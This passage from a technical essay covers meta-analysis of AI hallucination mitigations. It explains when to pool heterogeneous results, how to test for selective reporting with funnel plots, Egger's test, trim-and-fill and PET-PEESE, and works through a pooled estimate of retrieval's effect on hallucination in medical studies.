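Some reviewers decline to calculate a mean when I² is high. Brini and Leung call this a misunderstanding, since the random-effects model exists to combine studies whose effects differ. In their example, a review could reasonably pool studies of remote care for diabetes and chronic lung disease to estimate the broad impact of remote care, then separate them by disease. Without a pooled mean, readers will still draw an overall conclusion, probably by counting the wins or remembering the most impressive result, and both are usually worse than a weighted mean.

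The argument against pooling is that the mean may not describe any real setting. If a mitigation halves the odds of hallucinating on one kind of question and doubles them on another, an equal mix of the two has a mean odds ratio of 1. A developer who concluded that the mitigation does nothing would miss a large benefit on the first kind of question and a large harm on the second. Pooling more results would make the mean more precise but wouldn't fix this problem.

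Rücker and colleagues propose deciding in advance how much variation is acceptable. For example, a reviewer might judge that odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to combine, which would set the limit at a τ of about 0.22. By that standard, the variation caused by error types in the earlier example (τ = 0.12) would be acceptable, but the variation among the five retrieval results would not, since even the lower confidence limit for their τ is 0.32.

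A limit on τ is much better than a limit on I², but it still doesn't account for the mean effect. If a mitigation has a mean odds ratio of 0.30 and a τ of 0.3, 95% of true odds ratios lie between about 0.17 and 0.54. It exceeds the limit even though it works very well almost everywhere. A mitigation with a mean odds ratio of 0.95 and a τ of 0.1 stays within the limit, although it does harm in nearly a third of settings. It is more useful to check whether the likely effects would all lead to the same decision.

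If the results point in the same direction, the analyst should report the mean and the prediction interval together, however high I² is. If the direction depends on a moderator that the protocol named in advance, and there are enough results to show this, separate means are better than an overall one. When two or three results disagree strongly, a table of the individual results is less misleading than any pooled number. No value of I² justifies combining benchmarks that measure different things.

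The effects in the retrieval example vary widely, and five results are too few to establish why. An analyst could still publish the mean odds ratio of 0.61, but should put the prediction interval of 0.13 to 2.75 in the same sentence. A developer who read only the mean might install retrieval without first testing it on their own questions.

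## Testing for selective reporting

An analyst can pool only the results that researchers report. Selective reporting occurs when researchers are more likely to publish or highlight a result because it is favourable. They may abandon a whole study or leave a disappointing benchmark out of a published paper. The pooled mean then overstates how well the mitigation works, and the prediction interval is misleading too.

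Medical statisticians have developed several ways to detect selective reporting. Most rely on the fact that a small trial needs a large effect to look impressive. If unimpressive results go unreported, the remaining small trials will show larger effects than the large trials. Statisticians call this pattern a small-study effect, whatever its cause. In benchmark results, the pattern can easily have other causes, and the most common kinds of selection may not produce it.

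### The funnel plot and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each result's effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise results at the top. If all the results share one true effect and none are missing, the precise results sit close to the mean and the imprecise ones spread out evenly on both sides below, forming an upside-down funnel. Negative log odds ratios favour the mitigation, so if authors withhold small tests in which it did nothing or did harm, the bottom right of the plot will be empty.

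Some analysts add contours to the funnel plot to show which results are statistically significant. A gap in the plot suggests selective reporting if it falls among the non-significant results, and another cause if it falls among the significant ones.

Two people can easily disagree about whether a plot looks lopsided. In 1997 Matthias Egger and colleagues proposed a regression to test it:

yᵢ/sᵢ = a + b(1/sᵢ) + error

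Here yᵢ is the effect size and sᵢ its standard error. Multiplying by sᵢ gives yᵢ = b + a·sᵢ plus an error term, so a measures how much the effect changes as the standard error grows. If the plot is symmetrical, a should be close to zero. The coefficient b is the effect the line predicts for a test with a standard error of zero. Haghnejad and Farahati cite a rule of thumb from economics that selection is "severe" if a is significant and either above 2 or below −2.

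### Egger's test on the five retrieval results

The five results from the earlier sections give these values:

| Task | yᵢ | sᵢ | 1/sᵢ | yᵢ/sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | −1.61 | 0.30 | 3.33 | −5.37 |
| Medicine | −0.40 | 0.15 | 6.67 | −2.67 |
| Trivia | −0.10 | 0.10 | 10.00 | −1.00 |
| News | +0.05 | 0.12 | 8.33 | +0.42 |
| Law | −0.80 | 0.25 | 4.00 | −3.20 |

An ordinary regression of the last column on the one before it has an intercept, a, of −6.7 with a standard error of 1.6 (t = −4.2 with 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.02). The slope, b, is +0.67, which is an odds ratio of 1.96. Taken literally, these estimates mean that selective reporting is severe and that retrieval actually raises a hallucination rate of 30% to about 46%.

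Selective reporting of lucky results can't explain these numbers. If the true log odds ratio were +0.67 on every task, the prescription result would be 7.6 standard errors from it, which has a chance of less than one in ten trillion. The other four results would each be more than five standard errors away. No plausible number of unpublished tests could have produced five results that lucky. Either the true effects differ between tasks, or something other than luck biased the tests.

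If the effects do differ, the regression can't separate the influence of the standard error from that of the subject. The three specialist subjects (prescriptions, law and medicine) have the three largest standard errors, and retrieval may help more in those subjects. Adding subject type to the regression only changes a from −6.7 to −5.9, but its standard error rises to 2.9 and p to 0.18. Removing the prescription result instead of adding subject type raises p to 0.15.

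The estimate of +0.67 is also an extrapolation. The most precise result has a standard error of 0.10, and none of the five log odds ratios is above +0.05. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from −0.06 to 1.40.

Five results are too few for this test anyway. Cochrane advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and some reviewers follow that advice strictly. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a 2026 review, planned to use Egger's test but reports no results from it because every analysis had fewer than ten studies.

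Real trials can show the same pattern. *Electromyographic biofeedback-assisted pelvic floor muscle training for female stress urinary incontinence* pooled eight trials and found a t of −3.57 (p = 0.012). One large trial showed almost no effect, while several small ones showed large benefits. The review notes that the trials also differed in intensity, supervision and length of follow-up, and treats the result only as a possible small-study effect.

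Log odds ratios pose another problem because the effect and its standard error come from the same counts. Suppose three mitigations are each tested on 1,000 questions with a baseline hallucination rate of 20%, and lower it to 18%, 10% and 2%. The log odds ratios are −0.13, −0.81 and −2.51, with standard errors of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.24 if the runs are independent. The largest effect has the largest standard error because so few hallucinations remain, even though the tests are the same size and none are missing. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* describes a similar problem with another effect size. Using the number of questions instead of the standard error removes most of this artificial link.

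### Methods that correct the mean

Trim-and-fill, by Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie, estimates how many results are missing and adds substitutes for them. It assumes that the complete set would be symmetrical and that the missing results are the least favourable ones, whether or not they were significant. The analyst ranks all k results by their distance from the pooled mean, with 1 for the closest, and adds up the ranks of those on the favourable side. If this sum is T, the estimated number of missing results is

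[4T − k(k + 1)] / (2k − 1)

rounded to a whole number, or zero if negative. The analyst removes that many of the most favourable results, recalculates the mean, and repeats the process until the number stops changing. The removed results then go back in, along with a mirror image of each on the other side.

For the five retrieval results, the number of imaginary results the method adds depends on which mean is used. Around the common-effect mean of −0.23, prescriptions, law and medicine are on the favourable side, with ranks 5, 4 and 2. T is 11 and the formula gives 1.6, so the method adds two imaginary harmful results, which move the mean to −0.11. Around the random-effects mean of −0.50, medicine moves to the other side. T falls to 7 and the formula gives −0.2, so the method adds nothing.

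Egger's test can be significant when trim-and-fill finds no missing results in the same data. Trim-and-fill ranks results by their distance from the mean and largely does not account for whether the distant results are also the imprecise ones, which is what Egger's test measures.

PET-PEESE, which is popular in economics, extends Egger's regression. The precision-effect test (PET) checks whether b differs from zero. If it doesn't, the analyst uses b as the corrected estimate. If it does, b tends to understate the true effect, so the analyst fits a second regression, PEESE, with sᵢ² in place of sᵢ. Using the square assumes that selection has little influence on very precise tests, which usually find a real effect anyway. Both regressions treat any relationship between effect and standard error as bias.

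For the five results, PET has a p-value of 0.06, so the rule selects b, which is +0.67. If p had been just below 0.05, the rule would have selected PEESE, which gives +0.14. A small change in the data could therefore move the odds ratio from 1.96 to about 1.16.

Selection models are more explicit about how results go missing. They use the effects and standard errors to estimate both the mean effect and the chance that authors report a result, which usually depends on its p-value. Suppose a mitigation has a true log odds ratio of −0.20, every test has a standard error of 0.15, and authors report every significant improvement but only a quarter of the other results. About 27% of all tests, but 59% of the reported ones, will be significant improvements, and the reported results will average −0.28. An analyst who knew the reporting rates could count each of the other reported results four times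 and recover −0.20. A selection model must estimate those rates from the data, which requires many results on both sides of the significance threshold.

The methods that can run on five results give very different answers:

| Method | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| Common effect | −0.23 | 0.80 |
| Trim-and-fill, random effects | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| Trim-and-fill, common effect | −0.11 | 0.89 |
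| PEESE | +0.14 | 1.16 |
| PET | +0.67 | 1.96 |

An analyst who tried every method could support almost any conclusion, so the protocol should name one in advance. Haghnejad and Farahati report that a simpler precaution often works better than the random-effects model when reporting is selective. It keeps the common-effect mean, which gives small tests less influence, and widens the standard error to match the scatter of the results. For retrieval, it gives an odds ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.35.

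### How results go missing from benchmark papers

In medicine, researchers choose the size of a trial, and large trials are usually published because they are so expensive. On a benchmark, precision depends mostly on the number of questions. If a mitigation lowers the hallucination rate from 30% to 24%, anyone who tests it on TruthfulQA's 817 questions will get a standard error of about 0.11 for the log odds ratio, compared with about 0.05 on a benchmark with 4,000 questions. A funnel plot of 60 results from three benchmarks would therefore look like three horizontal bands, and Egger's test would mainly compare the benchmarks.

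Small test sets also tend to differ from large ones in subject and grading. Expert graders are expensive, so a set that needs them is usually small and specialised, like the 213 prescriptions that senior pharmacists checked. Large sets more often consist of general questions graded by an automated judge. If a mitigation has a larger reported effect on small sets, the cause could be the subject, the grading or selective reporting, and we can't tell which from the standard error alone.

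Selection models typically place their threshold at p = 0.05, but many AI papers contain no p-values or error bars. Their authors may care more about whether the new method has the best result in the table. A threshold at zero effect, or at the score of the best earlier method, would probably better match how results are selected. But few papers that introduce a mitigation report that it did worse than the baseline, so there may be almost no results that fall short of the threshold, which the model needs to estimate how often such results go unreported.

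The most serious mismatch is that authors can choose among benchmarks, models and settings within one paper. Suppose a mitigation has no effect on average, but its true log odds ratio varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.3. The authors test it on eight benchmarks, each with a standard error of 0.05, and report the four best results. The reported log odds ratios will average about −0.22, an odds ratio of 0.80.

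Larger benchmarks would hardly reduce this bias, because the authors are choosing between benchmarks on which the mitigation really works better or worse. The bias would be similar at every level of precision, so the funnel plot could look symmetrical. The results are accurate for those four benchmarks, but misleading if the analyst treats them as typical of all benchmarks.

### Asymmetry in research on people and AI

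Some meta-analyses of AI have more data and use experiments with human participants, which are better suited to the medical methods. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI to people working alone, and to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), and Egger's test showed strong asymmetry (p = 0.002). Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), with no clear asymmetry (p = 0.44). Both comparisons came from the same set of experiments, so experiment size alone can't explain why only the first was asymmetric. The researchers suggest that authors and journals care more about whether AI helps people than about whether the combination beats AI alone. They did not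 correct the first estimate, because many corrections overshoot.

They also argue that publication bias is unlikely to explain the second result, since researchers would prefer to publish successful combinations and the average was negative. If selection does favour success, correcting for it would only make the average more negative. Reasoning about the direction of the bias in this way is often more useful than a statistical test.

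In October 2026, the same three researchers released a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new experiments and update the results on a schedule. It contains 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them newer. Much as before, asymmetry was strong for the comparison with people alone (p < 0.001) but not statistically significant for the other comparison (p = 0.098), and trim-and-fill added no results to either. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't settle the matter.

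Missing results could explain the asymmetry, but *AutoAnalysis* also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. If experiments with crowdworkers tend to be larger, this difference would create the asymmetry even if every result were published. The software excludes preprints, so it can't show whether unpublished experiments had smaller effects. However, its method of running Egger's test inside a three-level model with cluster-robust standard errors would suit benchmarks well.

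The two tests also gave conflicting results in Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, the manual analysis that AutoSynthesis tried to reproduce. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added nothing. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the small sample and varied effects, and conclude that the risk of publication bias is low.

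That conclusion relies too much on trim-and-fill, which can easily add no studies when effects vary, as in the retrieval example. The 12 effects also came from only seven papers, too few for either test to be reliable. The funnel plot was mostly symmetrical apart from one small study with a large effect. In that study, the model tailored its arguments to each person, so the large effect may reflect a real difference in persuasiveness. The evidence supports "unknown" better than "low", though the distinction matters little here because the pooled effect was only 0.02.

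### Reviews that could not use these tests

Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, pooled 207 accuracy scores on biomedical questions. They ran no tests for publication bias, arguing that there is too little evidence to justify using them on proportions. This was sensible, because a raw accuracy score has no baseline. A score of 60% may be good in one paper and poor in another, so it isn't obvious which results authors would want to hide.

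The standard error also depends on the score. On the log-odds scale, a test with 31 questions, their median, has a standard error of 0.37 at 60% accuracy and 0.60 at 90%, so a funnel plot would look lopsided even if no results were missing. Mitigation effects do have a baseline and a favourable direction, so only this second problem applies to them.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 papers on routing, the choice of which model, or which part of a model, handles each input. The papers used so many different benchmarks, measures and baselines that their results could not be pooled, so the review counted how many papers claimed an improvement. Funnel plots and Egger's test need effect sizes, and the review describes them as "not applicable to vote counting".

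Instead, the researchers checked whether routing papers reported the outcomes they should. Routing usually trades quality against computing cost, but 21.8% of the papers reported only the effect on quality. The gap was larger for methods that blend the outputs of several components, where 47% of the papers didn't report computing cost. Of those that did, 43% found a reduction, which is only 22% of all the papers on these methods.

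In the review, papers that named a journal or conference were somewhat more likely than preprints to report better quality (78.8% against 73.5%), but no more likely to report using less computation. Journals and conferences may favour gains in quality, although better methods may also be more likely to get published. Nearly half of the papers mentioned at least one worse or mixed outcome, so authors do report some disappointing results. Of the papers with experiments, 75% gave no repeated runs or measure of variation, which would leave an analyst with few p-values for a selection model.

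### The survey of machine learning for fluid equations

The most detailed evidence of selective reporting in machine learning comes from physics. Engineers use numerical software to solve the equations that describe how air, water and other fluids move, and many researchers have tried to solve them faster with neural networks. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two approaches. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was better and four that it was worse.

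A fair comparison had to meet two conditions. The two methods had to be equally accurate or equally fast, since any numerical solver runs faster if it can be less accurate, and the numerical solver had to be an efficient one for that equation. Of the 76 papers that claimed an improvement, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition. The papers with fair baselines tended to claim smaller improvements. When the researchers repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the numerical solver performed better in seven.

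They also found several signs of missing negative results. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. Some papers gave running times for certain equations and not others. Three papers compared their method with a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract.

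McGreivy and Hakim also examined another family of neural-network methods, which researchers already know to be slower than numerical solvers. In a random sample of 60 papers on these methods, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed their methods were better. They conclude that authors almost always highlight a speed advantage and rarely report a disadvantage.

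The contrast between 80% and 8% partly results from how the papers were selected. The 76 papers had to compare speeds to be included in the survey, while the other 60 did not. Only seven of the 60 reported relative speed anywhere, and five of those seven (about 71%) reported it in the abstract, which is not far from 80%. The other 53 papers are still good evidence that authors tend not to measure or report a comparison they expect to lose, but they don't show how often authors hide a result they already have.

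McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof. The 79% figure also doesn't apply to hallucination research, where baselines are different. But the survey shows that an analyst can learn a lot without a funnel plot, by checking the baselines and looking for particular results that should be there.

### A grid of expected results

For hallucination benchmarks, the analyst can make a table with a row for each method and a column for each eligible benchmark. Each cell contains a result or the reason it is missing. Medical reviewers now have a structured tool for a similar purpose, Cochrane's *ROB-ME*, which covers both missing studies and missing results within published studies. Cochrane's training slides for the tool say that reviewers have put "too much focus on funnel plots".

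A missing result is suspicious only if there is reason to expect it. For example, the paper's code may include a script for the benchmark, the authors may have tested a rival method on it, or an early version of the preprint may contain a result that a later version drops. A result doesn't count as missing if the benchmark came out after the paper or tests something the mitigation can't affect.

Suppose four papers each test a new retrieval method, and all four have code for the same three benchmarks. The cells show invented log odds ratios:

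| Method | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.30 | Expected but missing |
| B | −0.60 | −0.40 | Expected but missing |
| C | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

The ten reported log odds ratios average −0.31. Both missing results are on TruthfulQA, where the other two methods did not help. If methods A and B did equally badly there, with log odds ratios of +0.05, the average of all 12 would be −0.25. If both clearly increased hallucination, at +0.30, it would be −0.21. To bring the average to zero, each missing log odds ratio would have to be +1.55, which means multiplying the odds of hallucinating by nearly five. The missing results make the methods look somewhat better than they are, but are very unlikely to account for the whole benefit.

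Unlike trim-and-fill, this calculation uses specific results that the authors could have reported, so the analyst can write to them and ask about those results. But the grid can't show methods that researchers abandoned before writing a paper, or prompts they tried before the one they published.

### Independent tests and preregistration

An analyst can estimate how much authors' choices of settings matter by comparing developers' results for their own method with other people's results for the same method, ideally on the same models and benchmarks. Suppose developers' results average −0.45 and independent results average −0.15, each with a standard error of 0.10. The difference is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.14, which suggests that developers get better results than other users should expect.

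Different authorship isn't enough to make a result independent. Many results for an existing method come from papers that use it as a baseline for a new one, and these may be too low because the baseline wasn't tuned carefully. Re-evaluations by researchers with no competing method, such as those of contrastive decoding, are more trustworthy. But researchers tend to re-evaluate methods they already doubt, so the analyst shouldn't assume that the same gap applies to every method.

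Preregistration addresses selective reporting before there are any results to hide. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but its size suggests that ordinary publication filters out many negative results.

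For a mitigation, the plan should specify the models, benchmarks, prompts, number of settings to try, grader, main outcome and treatment of abstentions. The plan's date is weaker evidence than it is in medicine, because a drug trial takes years, while a team can run a benchmark in an afternoon and register its plan the next morning. Registration is more convincing if the authors can't yet have seen the test, for example because the benchmark's creators keep the questions private or release them only after the plan is public.

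## What pooled results show about retrieval and prompting

The best-known pooled result on retrieval comes from a 2025 meta-analysis in JAMIA, a medical informatics journal. It included 20 of the 335 studies found in a search for biomedical studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared a language model with and without retrieval. A random-effects model gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that retrieval improves performance in biomedicine.

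The odds ratio compares the odds of a good result with and without retrieval, so a value above 1 favours retrieval. (If it compared the odds of hallucination, a value below 1 would favour retrieval.) If a model gets 60% of its tasks right without retrieval, an odds ratio of 1.35 means it gets 67% right with retrieval, and the ends of the confidence interval correspond to 64% and 70%. The log odds ratio is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.064, so chance is a very poor explanation for the average benefit. A hospital deciding whether to use retrieval for its own task would also need the prediction interval.

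### What a mixed pool says about hallucination

The JAMIA forest plot gives each study one odds ratio for the overall effect of retrieval on clinical tasks. One plotted study, by Zakka and colleagues, is probably *Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023), in which doctors rated answers to 130 clinical scenarios. Such ratings can cover completeness and safety as well as factual errors, while other studies of retrieval only count correct answers.

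An odds ratio for correct answers says surprisingly little about false ones, because a model can also abstain. In each of these invented examples, retrieval raises the number of right answers from 60 to 67 out of 100:

| | Wrong, without retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval | Odds ratio for right answers | Odds ratio for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model never abstains | 40 | 33 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
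| Model learns to abstain | 40 | 10 | 1.35 | 0.17 |
| Model stops abstaining | 10 | 20 | 1.35 | 2.25 |

In the last row, the model declines 13 questions, down from 30. It answers more questions correctly, but its hallucinations also double.

Mixing outcomes can change the result even within one study. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* used 120 clinical questions and 30 that tested safety and refusals. On all 150 questions, the odds ratio for accuracy with retrieval was 5.4 (interval 2.5 to 11.4). On the clinical questions alone, it was 2.0 (interval 0.9 to 4.7, which includes no effect). The overall figure therefore largely reflects better refusals, and an analyst who copied it into a meta-analysis would be pooling those too.

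The JAMIA result is good evidence that retrieval helped 2023 and 2024 models on biomedical tasks on average, but it can't be converted into an estimate of retrieval's effect on hallucination.

### Pooled hallucination rates

Other meta-analyses pool hallucination rates, but without a comparison. *Navigating artificial intelligence (AI) accuracy*, an American Society of Clinical Oncology abstract by Yoon, Lyu and colleagues, pooled the incidence of hallucination in answers to oncology questions. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making*, by Hao, Löckenhoff and colleagues, reviewed 56 studies and found an average accuracy of 76.2% overall and 67.4% for diagnosis.

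A pooled rate estimates how often the models in the included studies hallucinate. It could help someone decide whether an unaided chatbot is safe enough for patients. It can't show whether a mitigation works, even if the analyst pools studies with and without the mitigation separately. Suppose researchers test retrieval on hard questions, where it lowers the hallucination rate from 40% to 25%, and test unaided models on easy questions, where the rate is 20%. The pooled rates would be 25% with retrieval and 20% without it. Retrieval would look harmful, even though it halved the odds of hallucinating on the questions where it was tested.

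In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, eight systems with some form of augmentation (retrieval, multi-step agents or further training) put the right diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, against 35.4% for 11 unaided models. The two groups, which differ by 17 percentage points, came largely from different papers with different patients. Four papers compared an augmented system with its own baseline on the same benchmark, and all four found an improvement, of between 4.5 and 36 points. These comparisons are much better evidence of a benefit than the gap between the groups. The improvements also varied so widely that a single figure of 17 points would be of little use to a developer.

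### Four studies that count hallucinations

Pooling an effect on hallucination requires studies that count hallucinations both with and without the intervention. There are few of them, and reviewers usually summarise them in words, as *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* does in its narrative synthesis of research up to April 2025. Four medical studies are similar enough for a small pool. They can be used to test whether a model answering medical questions hallucinates on a smaller share of them when it is given documents that cover the topic than when it is not.

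The largest of the four is the guideline benchmark by Vollmer and colleagues. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cancer and put them to five models. For the retrieval runs, software split the 156-page guideline into short passages, searched them by meaning and by keyword, and added the best five to the prompt. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline, without being told which model wrote it or whether the model had used retrieval. The hallucination rate fell in every model:

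| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.11 |

All five odds ratios are within about one standard error of their average, although they look different. Each is based on one to three remaining hallucinations.

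In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built cancer-information chatbots from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some used the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, some used Google results, and some had no documents. They asked the chatbots 62 questions in Japanese, and a clinician checked the answers, consulting a senior colleague on unclear ones. The website covered only 31 of the questions, and those 31 belong in the pool because the other three studies also supplied relevant documents.

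The abstract of this study can mislead anyone extracting data. It reports a hallucination rate of 6% for GPT-4 with Google and about 40% for the chatbots without documents, but the 6% covers only the 31 questions that the website could answer. The rate for GPT-4 with Google on all 62 questions was 13%.

In the third study, Wada and colleagues asked a small Llama model 100 made-up questions about the contrast agents used in radiology. Eight answers contained hallucinations without retrieval, and none did with it. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* also cites this result in its review of earlier work. The fourth study is the prescription study by Liu and colleagues.

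### The pooled estimate

The following meta-analysis is an original calculation from these studies' counts. A negative log odds ratio favours retrieval.

| Study | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 42/213 | 10/213 | −1.61 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Oral cancer guideline | 106/250 | 10/250 | −2.87 | 0.49 | 32% |
| Cancer information | 27/62 | 2/62 | −3.14 | 0.85 | 19% |
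| Contrast agents | 8/100 | 0/100 | −2.92 | 1.46 | 8% |

Two of the standard errors depend on a guess about the correlation between models. The guideline study has 250 answers in each run but only 50 questions, and different models often get the same questions wrong. The table assumes a correlation of 0.25, which doubles the variance for the guideline study and adds a quarter for the cancer study, which has two models. Any correlation from 0 to 0.5 leaves the pooled odds ratio close to 0.09. The contrast study has a zero count, so it needs half a response added to each count and consequently has little influence on the pooled result.

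REML gives a τ of 0.66, and I² is 57%. The pooled odds ratio is 0.09, with a modified Hartung-Knapp interval from 0.02 to 0.40. (The normal interval is 0.04 to 0.22.) The prediction interval, with k − 1 degrees of freedom, runs from 0.007 to 1.2. For a model that hallucinates on 30% of questions, these become:

| | Hallucination rate with retrieval |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 4% |
| Confidence interval for the average | 1% to 15% |
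| Prediction interval for a new setting | 0.3% to 34% |

An average benefit is therefore very likely, and the odds should fall by at least a fifth in about 96% of comparable settings. All four studies found a large benefit, but the prediction interval still barely includes harm because four studies are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Without the contrast study, the mean barely changes, but the prediction interval widens to 0.002 to 4.1.

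The choice of documents matters more than these technical choices. The calculation uses the cancer chatbots that searched the official website. Replacing them with the chatbots that searched Google, on all 62 questions, changes the pooled odds ratio to 0.15 and the upper limit of the prediction interval to 2.5.

### Two comparisons that don't belong

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* looks like an ideal fifth study. It reports hallucinations in 1,026 of 1,260 readings of medical images without extra information, and in 849 of 1,260 with it. The odds ratio is 0.47, with a standard error of only 0.09 on the log scale if the readings are independent. Adding the study to a common-effect pool would give it 87% of the weight and move the pooled odds ratio from 0.13 to 0.40.

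But the extra information was clinical context about the patient, given to models that were describing a scan. The models had no documents to search. Knowing why a doctor ordered the scan may well prevent hallucinations, but providing that context is a different mitigation from retrieval, so the study doesn't belong in the pooled estimate for retrieval, however precise it is.

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* compares web retrieval with and without a whitelist, which restricts a model's search to approved websites. Both runs use retrieval, so the difference between them measures the effect of the whitelist rather than of retrieval itself. A search for "with and without" studies would find this paper, but its result could be pooled only with other tests of filtering.

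### Why the effect is so large

An odds ratio of 0.09 for hallucination is the same as 11 for its absence, about eight times the JAMIA figure. The difference is partly because these studies gave the models documents that suited the questions. In the guideline benchmark, the search returned the right passage in its top five results 92% of the time.

Ordinary searches are less reliable than supplying the source that contains the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, accuracy was over 90% when models received the abstract that contained the answer. The top three results of a PubMed search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 79.9% for GPT-4o-mini (odds ratio 2.6) and from 67.8% to 75.2% for GPT-5 (odds ratio 1.4), while random abstracts slightly lowered it. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that Rewthamrongsris and colleagues tested three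 models on questions about preventive antibiotics, and retrieval made two of them less accurate and left the third about the same.

The grading also favours retrieval. In the guideline and prescription studies, graders marked the model's answers mainly against the same document it had received. Vollmer and colleagues told every model to give recommendation grades where possible, and a third of their questions asked about the strength of recommendations or evidence. A model without the guideline has to recall these grades or make them up. This is a fair test of a guideline assistant, but it probably produces a higher baseline hallucination rate than most patients' questions would.

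Answers also became shorter, from an average of 484 words to 264. If false claims were scattered evenly, the shorter length alone would lower the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to about 26%. The observed rate was 4%, so shorter answers can explain only part of the improvement.

The most worrying evidence comes from the human reviewers. In the first round, three surgeons found hallucinations in 1% to 10% of the answers from the four open models without retrieval, and in 7% of those from a retrieval system based on GPT-5. In the later experiment, the software judge found them in 26% to 64% of the open models' answers without retrieval. The surgeons re-marked that round too, and their overall rate (16.5%) was close to the judge's (18.2%), so the switch from surgeons to software does not fully explain the gap. The standard for marking hallucinations apparently became much stricter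 between the rounds. If the baseline had been about 5%, retrieval would have had far fewer hallucinations to remove.

The surgeons could also tell which answers used retrieval, guessing correctly 98.5% of the time even after software had removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore put little weight on the human ratings when judging cause and effect. They concede that the judge may share the surgeons' bias, since they checked it against the same surgeons. Hallucinations also fell from 32% to 1% on their new set of 25 questions, which makes a fluke unlikely, but that test used the same judge and the same source.

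These biases are unlikely to explain the whole effect of retrieval. To produce a fall in the hallucination rate from 42% to 4% on its own, the judge would have had to miss nine in ten hallucinations in the retrieval runs and catch all of them in the others. But most of the biases push the results in the same direction, so pooling doesn't average them out. The same would be true of the weak baselines in research on contrastive decoding. The odds ratio of 0.09 is best read as the effect of giving a model the right medical document and grading its answers largely against that document. The benefit of a general search tool is probably much smaller.

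### The cost in unanswered questions

The pool counts only hallucinations, so it leaves out what retrieval did to useful answers. Nishisako and colleagues report enough to work this out for all 62 questions:

| Chatbot | Hallucinated | Other answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no documents | 23 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-4, cancer website | 0 | 22 | 40 |
| GPT-4, Google | 8 | 22 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 25 | 37 | 0 |
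| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 2 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 14 | 36 | 12 |

("Other answers" include some that the reviewers found unclear.)

With the cancer website, GPT-4 stopped hallucinating, but it also gave 17 fewer acceptable answers. All of that loss came from questions the website didn't cover. On the 31 questions it did cover, acceptable answers rose from 19 to 22 with GPT-4 and from 16 to 28 with GPT-3.5. Both chatbots declined to answer all of the other 31. That may be the right behaviour for a hospital, which can refer the patient to a person, but GPT-4 also declined to answer nine questions whose answers were on the website.

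If an acceptable answer earns one point and a hallucination loses c points, a change to GPT-4 helps when it raises the total score. Adding the website removed 23 hallucinations and 17 acceptable answers, so it helps when c is above 0.74. Adding Google removed 15 hallucinations and 17 acceptable answers, so c has to be above 1.13. For cancer advice, most people would set c higher than 1.13.

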